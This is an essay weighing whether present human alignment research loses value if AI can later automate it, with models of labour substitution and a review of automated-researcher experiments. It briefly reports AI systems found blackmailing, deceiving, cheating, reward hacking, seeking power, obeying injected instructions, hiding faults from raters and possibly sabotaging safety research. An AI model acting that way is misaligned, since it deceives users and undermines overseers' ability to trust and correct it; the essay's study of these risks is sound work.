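# What today's human alignment research is worth if AI can safely do alignment research for a long time

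## The claim that automated researchers will replace today's alignment work

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. Much of it looks like ordinary experimental science. For example, researchers train a model to stop deceiving its users or to resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its safeguards), then measure how often it still fails. Some of it is closer to philosophy, such as working out how people could supervise a system that knows more than they do. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, calls the experimental work empirical alignment research and the rest conceptual. He is fairly optimistic that people can evaluate the empirical work, because humanity has a good record with normal science. He is less optimistic about the conceptual work, which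 people check mainly by thinking about it.

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment research with little human help. Until recently, people did all of this work themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built such agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent works on one known failure, such as deception. It searches the literature, proposes a training method, trains a target model for about half an hour on a single chip, and keeps adjusting the method to improve the model's scores on public safety benchmarks.

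Many plans for advanced AI depend on a period, here called the safe-automation window, in which AI can do useful alignment research but is not yet able or inclined to cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith's milestone in *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* is safely automating alignment research at the level of top human experts. He cares about this milestone because the work may need a great deal of labour quickly, and human researchers are slow and few.

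A window is long if AIs do far more alignment work in it than humans did before it, and if people could make most preparations from scratch in that time. A large, fast AI workforce might meet the first condition in a few months, but that would still be too short for anything that takes two years regardless of how many workers it has.

The residual value of today's human alignment research is the difference it still makes to the outcome, given that a long window follows in which AI can safely do such research. A benchmark that took a team six months to build, and that AI agents could rebuild in an afternoon, has very little residual value unless someone needed it in the meantime. Later researchers supersede a piece of work when they redo or surpass it with so little effort that its absence would hardly have mattered.

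### The argument

The case for a low residual value has four premises.

1. AI systems can do useful alignment research before they are dangerous.
2. The period in which they can do so safely is long.
3. Developers really spend the AI labour on alignment, rather than on making the next model more capable.
4. People can trust the research that comes out.

The claim is that automated researchers would redo most of today's alignment work anyway, faster and probably better, so doing it now changes little. In 2014, well before AI agents could run experiments, the philosopher Toby Ord analysed the general question of when to spend labour on a future risk.

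Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also requires that later labour can substitute for present work. That is plausible for a training method, but much less so for anything with a long lead time, meaning the calendar time it needs however much labour goes into it. The argument may also be circular. If people can trust automated research only because somebody worked out beforehand how to check it, the argument assumes the results of the work it discounts.

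The premises match what the leading companies say they intend. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and has since joined the evaluation group METR, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to give AI systems a growing part in their safety work as the systems improve. Some of the companies are more explicit than others about expecting a crunch time when AI rapidly accelerates AI research. Anthropic's reason, given in *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), is that safety research has to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, calls automation a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence, although its researchers doubt that people could trust the output even of agents that weren't attempting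 sabotage.

### What a usable window needs

According to Cotra, the companies' plan makes sense only if three conditions hold. There must be a period when AI systems are capable enough to transform safety research but are not yet uncontrollably powerful and do not yet create unacceptable risk. People must be able to notice that this period is approaching. And it must last at least six months to a year, even without a drastic slowdown in AI progress. If AI instead crosses some threshold of generality and becomes vastly superhuman within days or weeks, the plan fails, and probably nobody would notice before it was too late.

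Even a long enough window could be wasted if AI capabilities arrive in the wrong order. Cotra gives the example of systems that are superb at AI research but poor at everything else, including safety research that closely resembles it. Perhaps they can only make the next generation learn from less data. For six months or a year, everyone could then know that time was short but have no useful AI labour to draw on, until the narrow systems found a design for a general one. She worries less about this for safety work that looks like machine-learning research, and says that friends of hers who do such work already get large speed-ups. The problem is worse for work further from coding and experiments, because AI systems improve fastest where feedback is quick and hard to fake, as when code either runs or doesn't. Moral philosophy and policy design don't provide that kind of feedback.

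Her conditions are for a *usable* window, which is much easier to get than a long one. Six months might be long enough for automated researchers to help a great deal, but far too short to make every preparation from scratch.

Cotra thinks the most likely failure is that companies will assign too little of their AI labour to safety. Companies say that AI will work on safety, but they don't say how much of it will, and they will be under heavy pressure from competitors when they have to decide. She imagines a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able people, of whom perhaps 100 work on safety, providing 100 researcher-years of safety work in a year. Half of the workforce would provide 50,000. The AI could therefore add modestly to the work of human safety researchers or produce far more than they do, depending only on what managers assign it to do. She would like companies to raise the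 safety share gradually beforehand, because large corporations are bad at abrupt changes of direction.

### Industry as the replacement

Later work by humans, as well as by AI, could supersede early alignment research. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, made a related case in a 2022 post, *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI x-risk*. "Takeoff" is the passage from moderately useful AI to AI far beyond human ability. If takeoff is slow, AI becomes a huge industry before it becomes dangerous. Systems that misbehave then cost their makers money, so many people with no particular interest in catastrophic risk work on fixing the misbehaviour, with larger budgets and models much closer to the dangerous ones. The earlier work of a small community on weaker models may matter little by comparison.

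John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that training hides problems. When a company trains a model on human ratings, raters mark down the faults they notice, and the model learns to avoid noticeable faults. A model that has become honest and a model that has learned which lies raters miss would both score well, so the commercial pressure Shlegeris relies on would disappear when it is most needed. If Wentworth is right, extra labour from industry or AI does not help much by itself, because everyone is working on the visible problems.

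The evidence since then partly supports each of them. Researchers have found ways to expose hidden problems in the laboratory, above all with "model organisms", models they deliberately try to make misaligned in order to study misalignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, as writing that these provide "a testing ground for iteration". Such research has found blackmail, deception and cheating, but it took people who were looking for problems. Ordinary product development would have had little reason to look for them, which is closer to Wentworth's picture than to a market that corrects itself.

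### Discounting other research and not alignment

People in the field have long used the prospect of AI labour to discount work other than their own. Anthony DiGiovanni objects to this in *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*. He often hears that research on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) makes little difference compared with alignment research, because aligned AI can do the s-risk work if alignment succeeds, and there is little hope of shaping the future if it fails. DiGiovanni points out that the leading plans also delegate alignment work to AI, arguably including its hardest parts, so anyone who discounts s-risk research because AI will do it should discount alignment research for the same reason.

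He adds two claims that he considers plausible and fairly common among alignment researchers. The first is that aligning models on tasks humans can evaluate isn't very hard, and that companies would do it anyway to get useful work out of the models. The second is that purely predictive models, which don't act as agents, could help with the tasks humans can't evaluate, with very little risk of a takeover. If both claims hold, AI will make much of today's alignment work obsolete.

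One reader accepted the charge and said they do discount alignment work for this reason. It is consistent to discount both alignment and s-risk research, or to value both more highly. DiGiovanni's point limits how differently the two can be valued, but not how much to discount them. He thinks alignment work is probably more likely than s-risk work to make a difference to its target, but that people overstate the gap.

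An obvious defence of treating alignment and s-risk research differently is that at least some alignment work has to come first, because nobody can safely delegate s-risk research, or anything else, to an AI without some reason to trust it. DiGiovanni's claim about predictive models was meant to answer this defence, but it has held up poorly because the automated researchers that Chen and colleagues built are agents that train other models.

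He also lists reasons for humans to go on doing some of the work, and they apply to both fields:

- People need practice at the research in order to recognise good work when an AI produces it, and to supply examples on which to train the AI.
- Doing the work gives evidence of how hard the problem is, which bears on whether anyone should deploy the AI at all.
- When each generation of AI helps to align the next, human input at the bottom can steer the whole sequence, and bad input can steer it somewhere catastrophic.

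He thinks reducing the race between AI companies would also be hard to delegate. All of these objections are compatible with AI eventually doing nearly all of the research. They are objections to the idea that the human work was done only for its results.

### Researchers who have changed course

If the argument were persuasive, one might expect some alignment researchers to leave because of it. The clearest departure is that of Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research and the safety organisation FAR.AI, who quit his AI safety job in December 2025. Transformer reports that he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work because he thinks current strategies will be enough and developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. He also thinks no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because progress is smooth and new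 models need so much capital. In his essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he bases his case on the behaviour of today's models, which he finds "really nice and somewhat naive". He says he is fairly but not fully convinced of the thesis.

Transformer's account doesn't include automation among the reasons. Garriga-Alonso would place a low value on today's speculative work because he thinks the remaining problem is small. The long-window argument works even if the problem is enormous, as long as someone else will solve it. His reliance on learning from failure is closer to the industry Shlegeris describes, and Wentworth's objection applies to it equally.

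David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has moved in a similar direction. In January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, assuming no further progress on alignment, from 40–50% to 5–8%. Transformer reports that he is optimistic about using weaker, aligned models to oversee stronger ones, so AI assistance plays some part in this change. But helping with supervision is a much smaller role for AI than taking over the research.

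Others draw a different lesson from the same models. Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), judges most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about later ones. Transformer quotes Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, as saying that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Some departures also count against the claim. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the fear that AI could cause human extinction. Geoffrey Irving is leaving the UK AI Security Institute to start another alignment research organisation, and gives family reasons for leaving in *Reflections on AISI*.

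Cotra has changed her plans because of automation more plainly than anyone else discussed here, but she did not give up on present work. At the time of her interview, more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went on salaries, and she expected that within a few years most of it might have to go on AI labour instead. In the meantime, she advised specialising, in many cases, in whatever AI will be worst at when the window opens, such as stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines, which takes a long time however good the planning is.

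### How far research automation has come

The best evidence on current automation is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the explanation, guessed that AI itself is the main cause, and found no bottleneck to progress. It understood that AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

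The figure of two is uncertain. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

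A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps. A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Write $g_C$ for the old growth rate of training compute and $g_S$ for that of software efficiency. If total growth doubles while compute keeps to its old rate, software must grow faster than before by a factor of

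$$\frac{2(g_S+g_C)-g_C}{g_S}=2+\frac{g_C}{g_S}.$$

Cotra puts this factor at perhaps 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain. Software progress needs both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so a factor of 2 to 3 requires 4 to 9 times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones faster, so she raises her estimate to roughly 10 times the labour. She calls this very uncertain, but Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

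This evidence all concerns capabilities research, so it supports the premise that AI can do useful alignment research mainly for empirical work, which uses the same skills and often has a score to improve. On whether such AI is still safe, METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Cotra's requirement that people notice the window in time may be getting harder to meet. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues evaluated public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and found that the relevant capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

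The most doubtful premise is that the period of safe automated research will be long. In her interview, Cotra expected AI to beat top human experts at all remote work in the early 2030s. After METR's assessment, she wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. These extrapolations rest on a short and heavily redacted record, and a bottleneck could still appear. But on those numbers, AI might do a large amount of research in the period, while the period itself would last a long time only if people deliberately slowed AI development. Cotra favours slowing it. If there were a clear sign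 that going from automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI would take a year, she would stretch that to ten years or more, with slow progress throughout rather than a pause followed by a jump.

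## How much later AI labour reduces the value of earlier human labour

Whether a long window makes today's research nearly worthless depends on how human and AI labour combine. Three simple models give quite different answers to the same example, which uses illustrative numbers. In the example, 1,000 people do alignment research for the three years before the window opens, for a total of 3,000 researcher-years. The window then lasts two years, during which developers have AI labour equal to 100,000 human researchers, the workforce that Cotra imagined inside one company.

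### If researcher-years simply add up

Suppose that alignment takes a fixed amount of work and that it doesn't matter who does it. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, in *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025), calls this the additive model. He thinks people rely on it, usually without saying so, when they claim that most of the relevant safety work will happen at crunch time. If all 100,000 AI researchers work on alignment, they match the humans' 3,000 researcher-years in 11 days, so without the thousand people the project would finish 11 days later.

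If only 100 of the 100,000 work on safety, as Cotra fears, they would need 30 years to match the earlier human work. In the two-year window they would provide 200 researcher-years, and people would have done about 94% of the total. The additive model therefore supports a low residual value for the earlier human work only if developers use much of their AI labour for alignment.

The model also treats every researcher-year as equally good. An AI workforce equal to 100,000 people at running experiments might equal far fewer at conceptual work, and it would then take much longer than 11 days to replace the human contribution to that work.

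### If human understanding multiplies AI output

Gietelink Oldenziel's alternative is a multiplicative model. People become research managers who direct AIs much as a professor directs graduate students, and the bottleneck is how well they can direct the work and judge the results. Write $H$ for the human researcher-years done beforehand, $A$ for the number of AI researchers, $t$ for the years they work, and $q$ for the quality of human direction. The total research $R$ is then

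$$R=H+At \quad\text{(additive)},\qquad R=q\,At \quad\text{(multiplicative)}.$$

Suppose the thousand people learn enough in their three years to raise $q$ by 10%. The AIs provide 200,000 researcher-years over the two-year window, so the improvement is worth another 20,000, nearly seven times the 3,000 that the people put in. Gietelink Oldenziel similarly guesses that understanding people build today is worth ten times as much in research output at crunch time.

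Present work is most valuable in the substitution model when developers assign little AI labour to alignment, and in the multiplier model when they assign a lot. With only 100 AI researchers, for example, a 10% improvement in the multiplier model yields 20 researcher-years over the window, which is worth very little.

The multiplier also has to last long enough to make up for the 3,000 researcher-years, which takes about 3.6 months in the example. If AIs learn to direct themselves sooner, the additive model gives the higher value. One reader who replied to Gietelink Oldenziel doubted that human supervisors would be the bottleneck for very long, and expected the limit to be how powerful an AI developers can safely deploy. On that view, better methods of overseeing AI would help more with any research problem than expertise in that problem would, and they would help with everyone's problems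 at once. Gietelink Oldenziel answered that nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe well enough to say that a method permits a stronger model at the same risk, and that learning to measure it would take the kind of fundamental research the reader wanted to put second. Even if the reader is right, earlier human work still multiplies AI output, but through oversight methods rather than knowledge of the subject.

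Another reader reported finding language models useful only for questions they could almost answer themselves, because the models usually give several convincing wrong answers before a right one. For someone who can't tell the right answer from the wrong ones, the multiplier may be below one, or even negative.

### If discoveries have to come in order

Some research has to be done in sequence. Suppose that solving alignment takes six insights, each of which depends on the one before, and that each takes people six months. Extra researchers wouldn't shorten the three years, but AI could if it worked faster than people. At ten times human speed, each insight would take 18 days and the whole sequence less than four months. If people had already found the first two, their year of work would save 36 days.

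Assuming a tenfold speed-up of the whole process is optimistic if part of each step is waiting for an experiment. If one of the six months is spent on a training run that AI cannot speed up, and the other five on thinking that AI does ten times faster, the AI needs a month and a half for each insight. Two insights that humans find early then save three months.

Even work that can be divided in principle takes skill to divide. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that useful research input depends on whichever is scarcer, labour or the "parallelization technology" needed to split up the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents work on one project, are one example of this technology. In the essay's example of a robot factory, engineers have to find, build and test improvements over several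 rounds. Adding workers can't eliminate the time those rounds take without something like an accurate simulator that lets engineers run the tests in parallel. Better tools would let more workers contribute usefully, so there is more reason to doubt that 100,000 AI researchers would do 100,000 researchers' work in the first month than in the twentieth.

### What the saved time is worth

Finishing earlier matters only if it makes the difference between finishing before the window closes and finishing after. Let $f(0)$ be the probability density that the work finishes just as the window closes. If earlier work saves a short time $\Delta t$, the chance of success rises by approximately

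$$\Delta P\approx f(0)\,\Delta t.$$

Suppose the chance of such a close finish is 5% per month around the closing date. Saving 11 days, or 0.36 of a month, then adds 1.8 percentage points to the chance of success. If the chance is 0.5% per month, it adds 0.18 points. In the multiplicative model, a 10% improvement shortens two years' work by about 66 days.

| Model | Time saved | Gain at 5% per month | Gain at 0.5% per month |
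|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, all 100,000 AIs on alignment | 11 days | 1.8 points | 0.18 points |
| Multiplicative, 10% better direction | 66 days | 11 points | 1.1 points |
| Serial, two of six insights found early | 36 days | 6 points | 0.6 points |

The lower figure usually applies when the window is long. The probabilities for all possible finishing dates add up to one, so a density of 5% per month can't extend over more than 20 months. If the window is six months and the problem takes about that long, a close finish is quite likely. If the window is ten years, the work probably either finishes years before the deadline or doesn't finish because something other than labour is missing, such as a way to tell whether a proposed solution works. Either way, 11 days don't change the outcome. They could still matter if the problem is so hard that it takes about as long as the window.

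A commenter under Nate Soares's *A note about differential technological development* makes a guess of the same form, offered as a feeling rather than an estimate. It concerns the period from when people understand roughly how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) to strong superintelligence. The commenter thinks each doubling of this period could be worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. At 1%, an extra month is worth about 0.12 percentage points if the period lasts a year and 0.012 if it lasts ten, both far below the illustrative figures in the table.

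The value of this early work is low but not negligible. If failure would kill everyone alive, three years' work by a thousand people that lowers its probability by 0.18 percentage points would save about 15 million lives in expectation. The long-window argument gives those people a reason to look for more valuable work, but it doesn't seem to be a good reason to do nothing.

### If the window is not entirely safe

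The formula also assumes that nothing goes badly wrong before the window closes. If AI systems carry some risk throughout the window, safety knowledge that exists at the start lowers the risk in every month that follows. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company's progress from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost everything, which takes 18 months at full speed. Each month carries some chance of permanently losing control of AI, and safety knowledge scales down that chance for all later models.

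The scenario uses risk judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% at full speed, with 5% of the company's computing power in safety research. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. If earlier researchers had already learned enough to halve the hazard of every model, the total would be 0.693 and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 50%:

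$$1-e^{-1.386}=0.75,\qquad 1-e^{-0.693}=0.50.$$

The company could achieve the same halving itself by putting all its computing power into safety for 2.9 months. But it has limited time to do this, because Gan assumes that a rival could overtake a company that fell more than a year behind its full-speed schedule. Reducing the final model's hazard to the proposed ceiling takes 5.8 halvings, or at least 17.2 months of this work.

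Nobody knows whether a thousand people could achieve one halving in three years. As Gan stresses, nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these units, and the 2.9 months come from fitting the model to the forecasters' judgments. Later research may also be more productive, and early knowledge may lose value as models change. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), finds that a company taking computing power from its customers for safety should generally do so early, since the knowledge then protects more of what follows. This reason for hurrying is strong if the early systems are already dangerous, but weak if they cannot cause a catastrophe, as the long-window argument assumes.

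### Which labour to use early, and which to save

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord 2014), written when dangerous systems still seemed decades away, describes five effects of timing on the value of such work. Nearsightedness favours waiting, because the further off a risk is, the harder it is to see which work will help. The other four favour starting early. Course setting, or changing direction, does more good the sooner it happens. Self-improvement, such as training, helps for more years if it is done early. Growth, through recruitment or investment, increases the labour available later. Serial depth is the need to finish some stages before others can start. Ord was least sure of this last effect, because the business examples he knew involved a couple of years at most.

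He thought it quite plausible that doing specific research early had less than a tenth of the value of doing it later, while early work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. He gave four reasons why early research might be worth so much less. It might address the wrong risk, it might address the right risk in the wrong way, somebody might have done it anyway, or later tools might make it much easier. The first two reasons are somewhat weaker now, because researchers can study systems that closely resemble the ones they worry about. The last two are early versions of the automation argument, and they have become stronger.

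Later AI labour can also weaken the case for early recruiting. Ord suggested that an early hour of recruiting might yield a hundred hours of labour later, but a hundred human hours are worth little beside 100,000 AI researchers, unless the recruits direct the AIs or influence what they work on. Ord still allowed for some early research on specific risks, because it attracts people and funders and shows which direction to take. One commenter argued more bluntly that people who do interesting research attract others interested in research, while those who only talk about doing it attract people who like to talk.

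Astronomers worked out an exact version of the choice between starting and waiting. In a half-joking paper, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), assume that a fixed budget buys twice as much computing power every 18 months. If a calculation would take $N$ months on today's machine, and its owners wait $s$ months before buying a computer, they finish after

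$$t(s)=s+N\,2^{-s/18}$$

months. Waiting saves time only if $N$ is more than $18/\ln 2$, or about 26 months. For a calculation of 41.2 months, the best plan is to take a year off, buy a faster machine and run it for 26 months, which saves 3.25 months overall. They should start anything shorter than 26 months at once. If the speed of AI research doubled every six months, the same formula would lower the threshold to about nine months, and a good many research projects would be worth postponing.

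Unlike the astronomers, who can wait a year and still have their money, researchers can't save a year of labour for later. The astronomers also have to keep using the machine they buy, whereas a research team can start a project by hand and give it to AI agents halfway through, so starting early doesn't delay the result. The reason to leave a large engineering project for AI is that the researchers could do more valuable work in the meantime.

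Money is closer to the astronomers' case, because funders can invest it now and buy AI labour later. Two models of this choice weigh the return on investments against the need to finish research in time, and neither supports saving all the money until AI can safely do alignment research. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) tentatively concludes that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and in some cases up to 35%. They were spending at most 3% at the time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* presents a model in which the best choice is to spend nothing on research yet if AGI is very unlikely within the decade, and around 3% a year as the median date for AGI comes closer.

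Saved money might also buy less than its owners hope. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI companies may keep their best models to themselves during the window, or charge a lot for them because the companies could use the same chips to build stronger AI. She suggested that a foundation could hedge against high prices by owning chips, or shares in companies such as Nvidia. She also doubted that her own employer could spend quickly enough, since a grant there might need approval from two to four layers of staff, and that process wasn't designed for spending a billion dollars in one field.

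### What takes calendar time

Steven Byrnes, in *“Endgame safety” for AGI* (2023), argues against moving resources from present research to later research. By endgame safety he means safety work left until people are experimenting with AI powerful enough to get irreversibly out of control. He agrees that researchers will know more by then and will have early systems to test. But he argues that they will be in a hurry, and that most work doesn't go a hundred times faster with a hundred times as many people. Conceptual research may take years, and so may persuading others of the results. Supporting tools take time to design, test and fix. A field that hires quickly ends up with people who know less and need training.

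A long window weakens several of these points, because Byrnes assumed a rushed endgame and human workers. Developers can copy a capable AI researcher instead of training new ones, and AI agents can write and test software quickly. Whether AI would also speed up conceptual research is an open question. If that research mainly takes thinking, the serial model suggests that AI might get through years of it in months.

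Two of Byrnes's points hold up better. The first is that evolution and plate tectonics won general acceptance partly because stubborn opponents died and a new generation replaced them, and faster research does not speed that up. The second is that early hints about safety can influence which kind of AI developers pursue, but once a known route to AGI is nearly complete, a safer alternative would struggle to catch up. Even researchers who can reproduce a failure such as deception may only hide it with a patch, or find that fixing it means starting again with another approach. A long window gives them time to start again, provided that the developers are willing to.

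Byrnes also holds that a later endgame is better because it gives researchers more years to work beforehand. A reader objected that the share of automated research that goes to safety could shrink during those years. At the time, three companies had the most powerful models and one of them focused largely on safety, so perhaps a third of automated research would go to safety. If five less careful companies caught up, the share might fall to an eighth. In the example with 100,000 AI researchers, that fall would remove more than 20,000 researcher-years of safety work each year, while a thousand people could do only 2,000 in two extra years. The objection depends entirely on the predicted shares, but it shows how easily a change in the use of AI labour could outweigh additional human labour.

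In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates how much extra work a short window would provide. He assumes that AI able to beat top human experts at virtually all intellectual work arrives within four years. Before that, on what he considers quite optimistic assumptions, there might be one year with AIs that triple the pace of research and one with AIs that speed it up tenfold. He then halves the benefit to account for delays in putting the AIs to use, work lost to safety precautions, and the difficulty of speeding up safety work, since safety research can be hard to check and some security work involves physical tasks or dealing with people. This leaves about six additional effective years.

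Adding six years to four gives ten, so ordinary human research would still be about 40% of the total. This is very different from AIs matching three years of human work in 11 days. Greenblatt's window is not long in the sense used here, and he expects much larger speed-ups from the later systems that beat experts. Cotra very roughly estimates that AI already gives Anthropic's capabilities researchers the equivalent of ten times their labour. If that figure measures the same thing as Greenblatt's, it suggests that the faster of his two years may be close.

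About five of Greenblatt's six years come from the tenfold AIs, so the developer has to be able to trust those systems not to sabotage the research. He points out that showing that they won't could be harder than showing that their more capable successors are safe, because the tenfold AIs can help assess their successors, but little AI help is available for assessing the tenfold AIs themselves.

### Three tests for what carries over

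Present work can keep much of its value in a long window if it meets at least one of three tests.

Early human work may keep its value if it has a lead time that AI cannot shorten. Work that takes two years needs an early start if the window for safe AI research lasts one year, but probably not if it lasts ten. Cotra's stockpiles of protective equipment might qualify. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives political examples, such as supporting candidates for junior offices who may hold influential offices years later, and building up an AI safety community in China. Most research code would not qualify. Theoretical problems are harder to classify. The reader who disagreed with Gietelink Oldenziel thought that a few years of human effort might make some hard-to-automate problems easy to automate. People would then need to do that part of the work early, even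 if AI did the rest.

People may also need some research at the very start, before AI has had time to produce it. Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote in *The Checklist* (2024) that by the time AI can automate large parts of research, developers will need to know how to get a lot of useful work out of it without anything going badly wrong. He also wanted people to start testing evaluations for later models early, because getting one right takes many attempts. A longer window doesn't help developers learn how to get useful work out of AI safely, because they can't safely use the extra years until they know how.

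The last test is path dependence, the tendency of early choices to shape later ones even when better options exist. Work passes this test if later researchers would otherwise have built on something worse and found it too hard to change, as Byrnes fears for the basic design of AI. Cheap AI labour makes many choices easier to reverse. A team of agents could rewrite a badly designed codebase over a weekend, but it would find it harder to undo a decision that thousands of people, several competing companies and a government relied on. Early work can also do lasting harm if it commits a field to a poor approach that AI then pursues at a hundred times the scale.

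## Experiments comparing automated and human alignment researchers

In the additive model, an AI researcher's output replaces a person's. Anthropic's researchers tested this twice in 2026 on problems with a clear score to improve, and the AI agents beat the people both times. In a study at Meta, agents built the tests themselves, and they did much better when people told them in detail what to build.

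### Repairing ten known failures

Chen and colleagues ran the broader of the two Anthropic experiments. Their agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models of two to seven billion parameters.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request wrapped in a trick prompt |
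| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions planted in a document or tool output |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
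| Reward hacking | Pursues a measurable stand-in for what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

The researchers chose failures that others had already found ways to measure. They also considered this work relatively safe to give to an agent, because fixed tests show whether a repair works and nobody has to judge the agent's reasoning.

Each run starts with four agents that search the literature and write a shared survey, including a recipe for every method they find. Five automated researchers then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one picks a method, describes it in a short paper before seeing any result, and submits its code to another AI that checks it against the rules. The researchers may not train on benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. A separate program then scores the trained model, and the researcher posts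 its result and code for the other researchers to build on. Each team of five tries roughly 150 methods.

For each benchmark $b$, the score is the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the training closes:

$$c_b=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}.$$

The baseline is the score before the agent's training, so a model that rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1. Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the overall score is the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each. This strongly favours methods that work on all the benchmarks. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 1% on a third scores 20%, compared with 60% under an ordinary average. A method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved scores zero.

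According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For each failure, Chen and colleagues also hid one benchmark from the agents. The top method on the leaderboard beat the original model on this hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

A further test used Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor invents situations meant to provoke the bad behaviour and an AI judge rates the conversation from 1 (safest) to 10. The selected methods improved on the original model for almost every failure, but by very different amounts. For prompt injection, the rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception, it fell from 7.5 to 5.7, although the same method had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did about as well, at 5.4. Chen and colleagues audited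 only four methods for each of these two failures, which is too few to say whether the benefit levels off. Still, the deception result suggests that closing 82% of the benchmark gap does not mean the model deceives 82% less.

The methods also had to leave the model's general abilities largely intact. The check covered general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following, but its samples were so small that a method failed only if a score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following got worse in all ten winning models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

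### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people, all of whom had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea to write a training recipe under the same rules as the agents, and a second expert reviewed it. The experimenters ran each recipe with three random seeds. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

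On three of those failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model inference, and the researchers earned $150 an hour. Running a team of five agents for 6.4 hours therefore costs about $128, excluding the training chips, while one human idea costs up to $1,200.

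The main weakness of the comparison is that people got one attempt and never saw a score. A team of agents working at an even pace would have tried about 20 methods in its first 6.4 hours. The deception entries suggest how much this matters. The best human idea and the agents' best method both train the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it, and they differ mainly in refinements. The human author described the recipe's settings as starting values to tune, but had no chance to tune them.

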